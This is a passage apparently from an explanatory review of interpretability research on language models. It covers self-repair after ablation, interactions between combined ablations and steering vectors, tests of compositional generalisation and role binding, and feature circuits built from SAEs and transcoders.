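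When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) contradicted that guess in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers that normally lowered the leading answer's score lowered it less. Together, these two effects restored about 70% of the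 lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for self-repair by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how much the score falls when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount was erratic. On some tokens the model repaired very little, and on others it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

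Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head contributed 0.5. If rescaling enlarges what remains by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

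They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds to this by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. If we ablate the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.3. If we ablate the neuron, the score rises by 0.7. Adding the two results predicts that ablating both will raise the score by 0.4, but it actually falls by 0.3. The effects fail to add, even though every step in this example is linear, because the neuron acts on the head's output.

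### A spare part or a standing counterweight

Compensation could come from a component that becomes active only when the feature is ablated, or from one that was already counteracting the feature and now has less to counteract. A single ablation can't distinguish the two, because it compares the normal signal with only one replacement.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then turned this signal down from its normal value (λ = 1) to neutral (λ = 0) and on to the value it has for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much other parts contributed to the right answer. A spare part should do little until the signal is weak enough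 and then switch on. The contribution of a counterweight should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ measures how strongly the part depends on the signal. A counterweight has a negative γ. For example, if own is 1 and γ is −3, the part lowers the score by 2 in normal operation and raises it by 1 when the signal is neutral.

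Of 81 later parts that the main neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal levels also predicted responses at the levels in between fairly well. In these cases, the apparent repair seems to occur because later parts that oppose the main neurons' signal oppose it less when it weakens. That makes the repair easier to explain, because anyone who knows a part's slope can predict how much it will compensate.

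It is less clear whether this accounts for self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues used one task and measured only the answer token. They also chose parts whose output vectors favour or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights among all parts could be quite different. The straight line also stops fitting once the signal goes far enough beyond λ = −1.

When a model had two main neurons, weakening both changed the rest of the model more than weakening either one alone. For small changes, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the untouched neuron carrying some of the signal when only one is weakened.

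### What single ablations add up to

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of ablating a set of parts is always the sum of the single effects plus corrections for every pair, triple and larger group. They went back to the task with Mary and John to find out how large these corrections are:

| What they ablated | Fall in the score gap |
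|---|---|
| The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads, predicted by adding the two | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads, measured | 3.68 |

The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working. Once the 26 are removed, the others push the model's output toward the wrong name, so removing them too improves performance. A single number therefore can't measure their importance in both situations.

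The backup heads responded differently when the researchers ablated the name movers. One raised the gap by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the ablation. Another lowered the gap by 0.36 before the ablation and raised it by 0.24 afterwards. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect before and after, so they weren't compensating for the ablated heads.

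The corrections also depend on what replaces the ablated output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its output on another sentence. The head's interaction with the rest of the network was usually very small when the two sentences differed by a single word, and grew as the sentences became less alike. The SAE residual similarly grew with the size of the removed contributions. Two studies that use different replacements can therefore disagree about a head's importance without either being wrong.

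Checking every combination is hopeless, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random sampling isn't a safe shortcut either. Wang and colleagues removed sets of heads from their 26-head explanation and from the full model, and checked that the two still behaved alike. With random sets they did. When the researchers searched for sets that would cause trouble, they found some that made the two differ by as much as 87% of the original score gap. (Some methods that split a network's weights build this kind of test into training, by requiring that the parts an input doesn't need can be ablated in any combination.)

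### Adding several steering directions at once

Interactions also matter when someone steers a model in several ways at once. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each applied at a different layer. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

Single effects predicted the results badly, with a residual of 0.64, compared with less than 0.09 in the main experiments. Adding pairs cut the residual to 0.39 and improved the match between predicted and true rankings from 0.5874 to 0.7790. The benefit varied by subject, with the match rising from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry questions but falling from 0.51 to 0.42 for law.

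The result is probably worse partly because each direction acts on an activation that the earlier directions have already changed. Using accuracy as the measure may also contribute, since a tiny change in the scores can flip an answer between right and wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these matters.

Other studies of combined steering test only whether each intended effect still appears, which is a weaker requirement than additivity. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that merging several steering vectors into one mostly failed, while adding each vector at a different place in the model worked better. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues followed this up in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) with vectors for answering in another language, for brevity and for complying with harmful requests.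 They added each vector at the layer and strength that worked best for it alone. In the four models they tested, the language vector worked together with either of the others, and combining all three partly worked.

Kang and colleagues link this success to the vectors being nearly at right angles. The language and brevity vectors were further from right angles in later layers, where combining them became less reliable. The scores still don't establish that the effects add, because an answer in German could be shorter than usual but not as short as the brevity vector alone would make an answer in English.

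Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had less success with writing styles. They combined up to four steering vectors for preferences such as similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book. They tried four methods, including putting each vector in a different layer and adjusting the vectors to be at right angles to each other. With every method, adding more vectors weakened the styles, and settings that strengthened the styles tended to make the text less coherent.

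Averaging explains some of this loss. Two of the four methods average the vectors, so with four vectors each one gets only a quarter of the weight, and its effect would shrink even in an additive network. Many of the styles were also hard to produce with a single vector. But averaging can't explain the losses with the other two methods. Putting vectors at right angles stops one from changing how far the activation points along another, but a later neuron that takes input from both can still combine them, as in the AND example.

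## Testing whether known parts recombine in new combinations

The additivity tests combine parts that were already active together on an ordinary prompt. A network that passes them might still fail when familiar parts appear in an arrangement absent from its training data. The ability to handle such arrangements is known as systematicity. Researchers disputed whether neural networks could have it decades before large language models existed.

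### John loves Mary, Mary loves John

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property called systematicity. They explained this by proposing that the two thoughts have the same constituents in different places, and that the mind has operations which depend on the places and work for any constituents. A network that learns only associations might handle both sentences, but this would be an accident of its training, since it might just as easily learn one without the other.

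Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about ordinary neural networks guarantees systematicity, a weaker claim than the one people often remember, that networks can't be systematic. As Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, they had no objection in principle to a network that implements a symbol system. Refuting them would therefore take a training method that reliably produces systematic networks, not just one systematic network.

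Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied by showing how a vector can encode the place of each constituent in a sentence. Suppose a network stores John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1). If it represents a sentence as the sum of its features, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both become (4, 3) plus the vector for "loves", and no later layer can recover who loves whom.

Smolensky's method, the tensor product, gives each role a vector too, say (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the beloved. To bind a name to a role, multiply every number in the name's vector by every number in the role's vector. Then add up the results:

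| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Lover | John: 1, 1, 2, 2 | Mary: 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Beloved | Mary: 3, −3, 1, −1 | John: 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The sums now differ, and a later layer can recover the names. To find the lover in the first sentence, the layer can multiply each pair of numbers by the lover's vector (1, 1), add the two products, and halve the result. The pair (4, −2) gives 1 and the pair (3, 1) gives 2, and (1, 2) is John. Using (1, −1) instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary. These steps work for any name, including one that has never been the lover before.

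Tensor products make it hard to assign one direction to each feature. John's vector is (1, 1, 2, 2) as the lover and (1, −1, 2, −2) as the beloved, and these vectors are at right angles. An SAE trained on such activations could easily learn a separate latent for each, with nothing to indicate that both are about John. The full representation is still a sum of name-role pairs, but each pair is the tensor product of its name and role vectors.

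A network could also avoid multiplication by storing every pair, such as "John as lover", as a separate feature. With 10,000 names and ten roles, it would need 100,000 features, whereas the tensor product needs only 10,010 name and role vectors. The network would also have no feature for a pair it hadn't encountered. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues think language models are unlikely to rely on this method.

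None of this proves that trained networks use tensor products. Smolensky wrote in 1990 that the learning methods of the time seemed too weak for a network to learn linguistic representations by itself.

### Holding combinations out of training

The usual behavioural test is to train a network on all the parts but only some of their combinations, then test it on the remaining combinations. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) uses a clean version of this design, with an artificial world of 40,000 simple facts of the kind that answer "Who is Barack's wife?". The training data includes all of these facts, along with two-step questions such as where Barack's wife was born, but no two-step questions that involve a reserved set of 2,000 facts. The test consists of two-step questions about the reserved facts, so the network can't rely on memorised two-step answers.

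Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni popularized this kind of test in 2018 with SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. A network might learn "jump" in isolation and "walk twice" as a phrase, then fail on "jump twice". According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), the networks of the time had high training accuracy but failed catastrophically on such recombinations. On COGS, the 2020 benchmark behind the "hedgehog" errors, transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training but 16–35% on new kinds of combination.

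In 2023 Lake and Baroni presented a network that seemed to pass. They trained it on many small invented languages, a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. In each language, nonsense words stand for colours or for operations on them, so "dax" might mean red and "fep" might mean "repeat what came before". The network gets 14 translated phrases and has to translate new ones. Because the meanings change with every language, the network can't memorise them. Lake and Baroni reported that it matched or exceeded human performance, and offered this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

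### What the practised network could not do

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained Lake and Baroni's transformer and got 95.2% on the standard test. But 178 of the test's 200 languages combined three types of rule that had already occurred together in training, and only one language had a new type of rule. The test therefore mostly measures whether the network can attach new words to familiar patterns.

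Willkomm and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as phrases grew from two words to eight, all within the training range. It fell to 16.3% at nine words, one more than in training. Accuracy was 95% on new pairings of familiar rule parts. But it was usually below 50% when a rule had an unfamiliar property, such as ignoring one of its inputs, even though the examples demonstrated that rule just as often.

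The most telling experiment used two rules, one that reverses the order of its inputs and one that keeps it. The examples showed both rules and both ways of combining two of them, and the network reproduced every example. The researchers then asked for three steps in the order reverse, keep, reverse. They also asked for the inner part alone, and for the outer step with the correct inner answer filled in. The network got both parts right in 98.8% of cases but never got the whole query right. It answered queries with three reversals perfectly, so length wasn't the problem. In about 80% of cases, its answer to the mixed query was the correct answer for three reversals.

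Lake and Baroni said their method should work only on languages like those in training, so the failures on longer phrases and new types of rule don't contradict their claim. The failure on the mixed query is harder to reconcile with it, because the rules and lengths were all familiar.

Woydt and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Lake and Baroni's own network got only 41% correct in its worst test language, where it confused a word for "twice" with one for "thrice", although the examples were enough to tell them apart. The two papers share several authors, so their conclusions are not independent. Both papers concern small networks and one training method, and no one knows how well people would do on the mixed queries. Still, a method that fails on these queries doesn't provide the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

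### What large models do

Large language models handle new combinations much better than the networks that failed on SCAN. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, on six tasks with randomly assembled inputs. The model scored above 96% on arithmetic, running short programs, changing tenses and forming questions, 94% on putting sentences into the passive, and 76% on syllogisms. The sentences to be made passive included complicated ones about, for example, a swimmer whom a politician advised and who avoided an accountant. Few of these exact sentences can have been in the model's training text, and GPT-OSS-20b is far from the strongest model now available.

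These scores don't come from a hold-out test like SCAN's, though, because the words and sentence patterns are common and no one outside the developer can check which combinations the training text left out. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that the size and variety of the training text could hide the weakness they found in small networks. They cite cases where language models got the parts of a problem right but the whole wrong, although much of that evidence comes from earlier models.

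Training data also matters at this scale. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3-8B became significantly better at predicting the output of code after fine-tuning on examples that included equivalent compositions. This suggests that the models' skill depends on the examples they were trained on.

### Predicting the vector of an unseen combination

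Researchers can also examine the model's vectors instead of its answers. If a network builds its representation of a whole from representations of the parts, they should be able to predict the vector for a new combination.

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested this on compound words. They used BERT, an older language model, and embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. They predicted the vector for a word such as "bookstore" from the vectors for "book" and "store", then repeated this for 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". For Mistral's model, the sum of the two vectors had an average cosine similarity to the compound's actual vector of 0.854 for real compounds and 0.862 for invented ones.

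BERT's average cosine was even higher, at 0.891, but this is misleading because BERT also gives similar vectors to unrelated compounds. Nagar and colleagues therefore compared the matches' scores with those of random pairs of compounds. The two sets of scores were well separated for the three newer models but overlapped heavily for BERT.

Addition also ignores order, so it predicts the same vector for "houseboat" and "boathouse". The best predictor was ridge regression, which learns one matrix for the first word and another for the second. It raised the average cosine for the three newer models from 0.772 to 0.868.

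Nagar and colleagues conclude from the invented words that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. This conclusion seems too strong, since all the models had been trained. "Zoodough" is also an easy case. It has no established meaning that could differ from those of its parts, and a model that splits it into "zoo" and "dough" might produce something close to their sum almost automatically.

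Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, predicted sentence vectors from the concepts each sentence contains. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" contains a location, a theatre name and a genre. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same concepts, which gave one vector for each of 90 combinations of 47 concepts. They left out one combination, used the other 89 to estimate a vector for each concept, and added the relevant concept vectors to predict the vector of the missing combination. Predictions of this kind tended to improve as a model's training went on. They also tended to improve in deeper layers, before declining at the top.

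This is a fairer test of recombination, because the method is never given the combination it has to predict. But averaging removes whatever is specific to a sentence, and a list of concepts doesn't record how they are arranged, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still confuse who loves whom in a sentence.

### Editing the role of a word

McCoy and colleagues tested directly whether networks represent how parts are arranged, by checking whether their activations behave like tensor products. They decided in advance what the parts and roles were, for instance that "polite" is the adjective describing the object. They then trained vectors for the words and roles, along with a matrix, to reproduce the network's activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the original activations with the reproductions and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

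Researchers replaced GPT-OSS's activations for the variable part of the input at every layer. When the replacements used roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. Replacements that gave every word the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, worked worse.

They could also edit a single role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as the object's adjective and added those for "polite" as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing the activations at a word was usually enough to replace it with another. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they edited other tokens too, so the model seems to spread information about structure more widely than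 information about words.

The method might have succeeded by learning a separate vector for each word-role pair. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues kept some pairs out of its training and tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network stored pairs separately, the method could only guess where the leftover words went. With three words and three empty places, a guess would be right one time in six. The method did substantially better than guessing on most of the networks, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

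That is probably the best evidence so far that large models represent words and roles as separable parts. But all of the pairs may have been in GPT-OSS's training data, because the researchers withheld them only from their own method. They also chose the roles by hand for narrow tasks. Their equation can imitate several other ways of binding, so its success doesn't show which one the model uses.

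### Keeping attributes with the right entity

A transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, which gives it an option that Smolensky's single vector lacks. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models can bind two tokens by adding the same abstract tag, a binding ID, to both. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) gives the example "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". "Alice" and "friendly" share one tag, and "Bob" and "tall" share another. To answer, the model looks up Bob's tag and finds the attribute with the same tag.

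This uses only addition, but it works only while the tokens stay separate. Adding all four activations together gives the same result whether Bob is tall or friendly.

When a text gives several facts about each person, one tag per person isn't enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts like this, for example one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the activations for the cities form a rough grid. One direction corresponds to the order in which the people appear and the other corresponds to the order of the relations, so "Berlin" is in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

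Dai and colleagues then moved activations around the grid. A city's score was highest when its activation was in its own cell and fell as the activation moved away. Shifting the relation by one step made the original answer less likely and the neighbouring cell's answer more likely, while disturbing random directions had little effect. A person and a relation therefore act as two coordinates that can be changed separately, at least in these short, controlled texts.

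Longer lists are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three ways in which models retrieve the right item, using pairs of texts that separate them:

| Text | Ann | Joe | Pete | Tim | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ale | jam | pie | tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other | pie | ale | jam | tea | What does Ann love? |

In the other text, Joe comes first and Ann second. The researchers copied the activation from the end of that text into the model while it read the original. The model should now answer "jam" if the activation holds a position ("the second person"), "ale" if it holds Ann's name, and "pie" if it points directly to the answer.

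Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters all used position, names and direct pointers to find the answer. With 20 people in the list, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, the positional signal spread over neighbouring positions and accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, and the models relied more on names and direct pointers. A formula that combined the three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

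*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can forget a pair or remember it but fail to reach it, and that recall depends on the product of the two success rates. Recall scores alone therefore can't distinguish the two failures. A model that retains 90% of pairs and reaches 60% of those has the same recall as one that retains 60% and reaches 90%.

### Swapping the country and the question together

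Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to recombine SAE latents inside a running model. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts about the capital, currency and language of ten countries. They discarded latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, then linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together within each prompt. The linked latents formed groups, which they call components, for things such as China, Nigeria and capital cities.

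They then asked about China's currency, set the latents in the "China" and "currency" components to zero, and amplified those for "Nigeria" and "capital". The model answered "Abuja". They did the same with translations of English words and with changes to verbs, such as putting them into the past tense:

| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
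| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, the last figure is about what we would expect if the two swaps failed independently, since 0.96 × 0.93 is 0.89. For translation, the same calculation gives 0.74, which is higher than the observed rate, so combining the swaps caused some extra failures. Swapping only the most influential latent for each concept and relation worked less well, with 75% success for double swaps on country facts. The useful part here seems to be a group of latents spread over many layers.

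Tests with verbs often failed. When the researchers tried to make the model answer a question about the antonym of "break" with the capitalised word "Include", it answered "Exclude", so the original request for an antonym still had some effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that a relation such as "antonym" has no fixed set of words to promote and may depend more on attention heads.

The country result is impressive but doesn't test a new combination in the SCAN sense, because the model already knew the capital of Nigeria. The researchers also built each country's component from prompts about all three relations, and chose components partly by how predictably each one changed the output. A harder test would be to build the "Nigeria" component without any prompts about capitals and then combine it with the "capital" component.

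### Right answers without separable parts, and the reverse

Li and Webb trained small networks on a task where they could compare behaviour and mechanism directly. A network reads an example with the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two words of a new one, and has to supply the third. After "cup pen cup, hat box", the answer is "hat". They tested whether a network represents the pattern separately from the words. For each pattern, they took the network's average activation at the example's third word, then added the difference between the two averages. If the network represents the pattern separately, the answer should change to "box".

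With a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns to learn, networks reached 95% accuracy on new prompts, but the edit changed the answer as intended only 5% of the time. With ten patterns, the edit worked 95% of the time. It also worked much more often when the two-pattern networks were trained long after they reached 95% accuracy, so the separable part appeared after the networks had learned to answer correctly.

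In another version, every word filled only one role, A or B, throughout training. The networks were nearly perfect on similar prompts, but the edit almost never worked. Networks with a small vocabulary then failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles. They had apparently learned which words go where rather than the pattern. A failed edit can't prove that a network has no separable part, because the network might store the pattern in a form the edit misses.

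Given enough variety in its training data, a plain network without attention passed the same intervention test in all five runs. This suggests that separable parts can emerge without an architecture that favours them, though still without the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

Separable parts don't guarantee systematic behaviour either. Suppose a network stores "John loves Mary" as a perfect tensor product, but its later layers find the lover with a lookup table that covers only names that had that role in the training text. The activations would show John and Mary correctly bound to their roles, but the network would fail when the lover's name wasn't in the table. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest that networks may fail on benchmarks such as COGS because they develop compositional representations only for combinations that appeared in training. Testing this requires knowing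 which combinations those were, which is easy for Li and Webb's small networks and very hard for a large language model.

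## Replacing the network with its features, one prompt at a time

In most of the tests so far, researchers changed a few latents and left the rest of the computation to the original network. If the latents together explain the behaviour, researchers should also be able to rebuild the computation from latents and get the same output. They usually try this one prompt at a time, because only a few hundred of a dictionary's millions of latents are active on any one token.

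### Circuits made of latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, kept the original network and wrote its activations in terms of SAE latents. An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, so they kept the leftover part as an error term:

activation = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

The two sides are equal, so the network's output doesn't change. Each latent and error term then counts as a step in the computation.

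One of their tasks was verb agreement. After "The girl that the teacher sees" the model should prefer "has", and after "The girls that the teacher sees" it should prefer "have". For each latent, they estimated how much this preference would change if the latent took its strength from the other sentence. Measuring that directly would take a separate run for every latent, so they used the slope of the preference with respect to the latent's strength:

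effect ≈ slope × (strength in the other sentence − strength in this one)

The slopes for all latents can be computed at once. A single slope underestimated some effects in the early layers, so they averaged the slopes at ten points between the two strengths. They kept the latents and error terms with the largest effects, chose the connections between them in a similar way, and called the result a sparse feature circuit.

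Marks and colleagues scored a circuit by replacing everything outside it with its average value and measuring how much of the full model's performance was left. About 100 nodes (latents and error terms) recovered most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half the performance of Pythia-70M and about 50,000 for Gemma-2-2B. However, the neuron circuits included coordinates of the residual stream, which weakens the comparison because there was never much reason to expect those coordinates to mean anything. An error term also counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, which can hold far more information than one latent. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

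Circuits small enough to label by hand had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and they recovered only 21% of the models' performance. Some of their latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. Marks and colleagues' faithfulness score compares only outputs, so a circuit could score well and still work differently from the network.

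### Transcoders

SAE latents describe the activations on either side of an MLP layer, but not what the MLP does in between. The effect of a latent before the MLP on a latent after it passes through thousands of neurons, and it changes with the state of those neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem with transcoders. A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

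MLP(x) ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Once transcoders replace the MLPs, one latent can affect a later one directly through the residual stream. The effect is the first latent's strength, which depends on the text, multiplied by a fixed weight. The weight measures how well the first latent's output vector matches the pattern that the second latent detects. If the strength is 2 and the weight is 1.5, the first latent adds 3 to the second latent's input. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they at least roughly matched SAEs in sparsity, accuracy and ease of interpretation.

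In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent writes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. This helps because models often repeat a step in many layers. When a model completed an analogy about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version merged into latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

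### Running the network on its substitutes

Replacing every MLP with transcoder latents produces a replacement model, which still uses the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest tokens. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely token matched the original's about 50% of the time.

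The substitutes were fairly accurate layer by layer, with an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. But they were trained on activations from the original network, and in the replacement model each later substitute receives the slightly wrong output of the earlier ones. Suppose every layer adds one unit of error and enlarges the error it receives by 10%. If the errors all point the same way, the total after 18 layers is about 46 units, compared with 18 if no layer enlarged the error it received. Real errors can also cancel, or push a latent across its threshold and change the computation abruptly.

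For a single prompt, researchers can keep errors from accumulating by adding back what the features miss at each layer, as Marks and colleagues did with their error terms. Ameisen and colleagues call this a local replacement model. Its output on that prompt is exactly the same as the original model's, but only because of these corrections.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. To find out, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents drove which others and the output:

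1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its activations, its attention patterns and the latents that are active on each token.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from each earlier one. They also freeze the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error node for the difference between the MLP's real output and the substitute's.
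4. They trace the direct effect of each node on each later one. Because everything between the latents is now linear, these effects add up exactly to the input of the later latent.
5. They prune the graph. For each node, they add up the influence of all its paths to the output and discard the least influential nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then group latents with similar roles by hand.
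6. They change groups of latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the finished graph, "Dallas" latents drive "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents drive latents that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to latents that promote the word "Austin". A shortcut also bypasses the "Texas" latents.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. They then replaced the "Texas" latents with the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a Texas step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California.

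The same swap worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger edits, so the later steps may not treat every place quite the same way.

### How often interventions agree with the graph

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts, ablating every latent in each graph and measuring how much each later latent changed. The sizes of these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph, where 1 would mean the same order. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others, but far from a full account of the effects.

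Some of that agreement is almost automatic. Lindsey and colleagues froze the attention patterns during the interventions and held the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so a latent's direct effects on the next latents were nearly certain to match. Agreement on the later effects is the informative test. In the case studies, they often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero did too little, and they typically chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. However, they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

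The agreement can be rough. Haiku, for example, calculates 36 + 59 with one set of latents for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

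In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine of about 0.8) but already differed noticeably (normalised squared error of about 0.4). The differences grew over later layers, more in the size of the effects than in their direction. The local replacement model matches the original exactly before the change, but drifts away from it afterwards.

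Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling partly causes the errors in size.

### How much of the graph runs through error

Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one ends there. Two scores measure how often this happens. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than error, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes.

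The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because losses multiply along a path. If every node gets 10% of its input from error, the completeness score is 0.90 however long the paths are. But over a path with five such steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence comes from the prompt.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available model with 36 layers. They averaged over 100 prompts and compared several rules for deciding which latents are active:

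| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variation missed | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best case, about 38% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better graph. JumpReLU left the most variation unexplained but came second on both scores, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents.

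Both scores ignore whether an effect is positive or negative, so two large effects that cancel each other out would still count as a lot of explained influence.

### Rare abilities and the contents of the error

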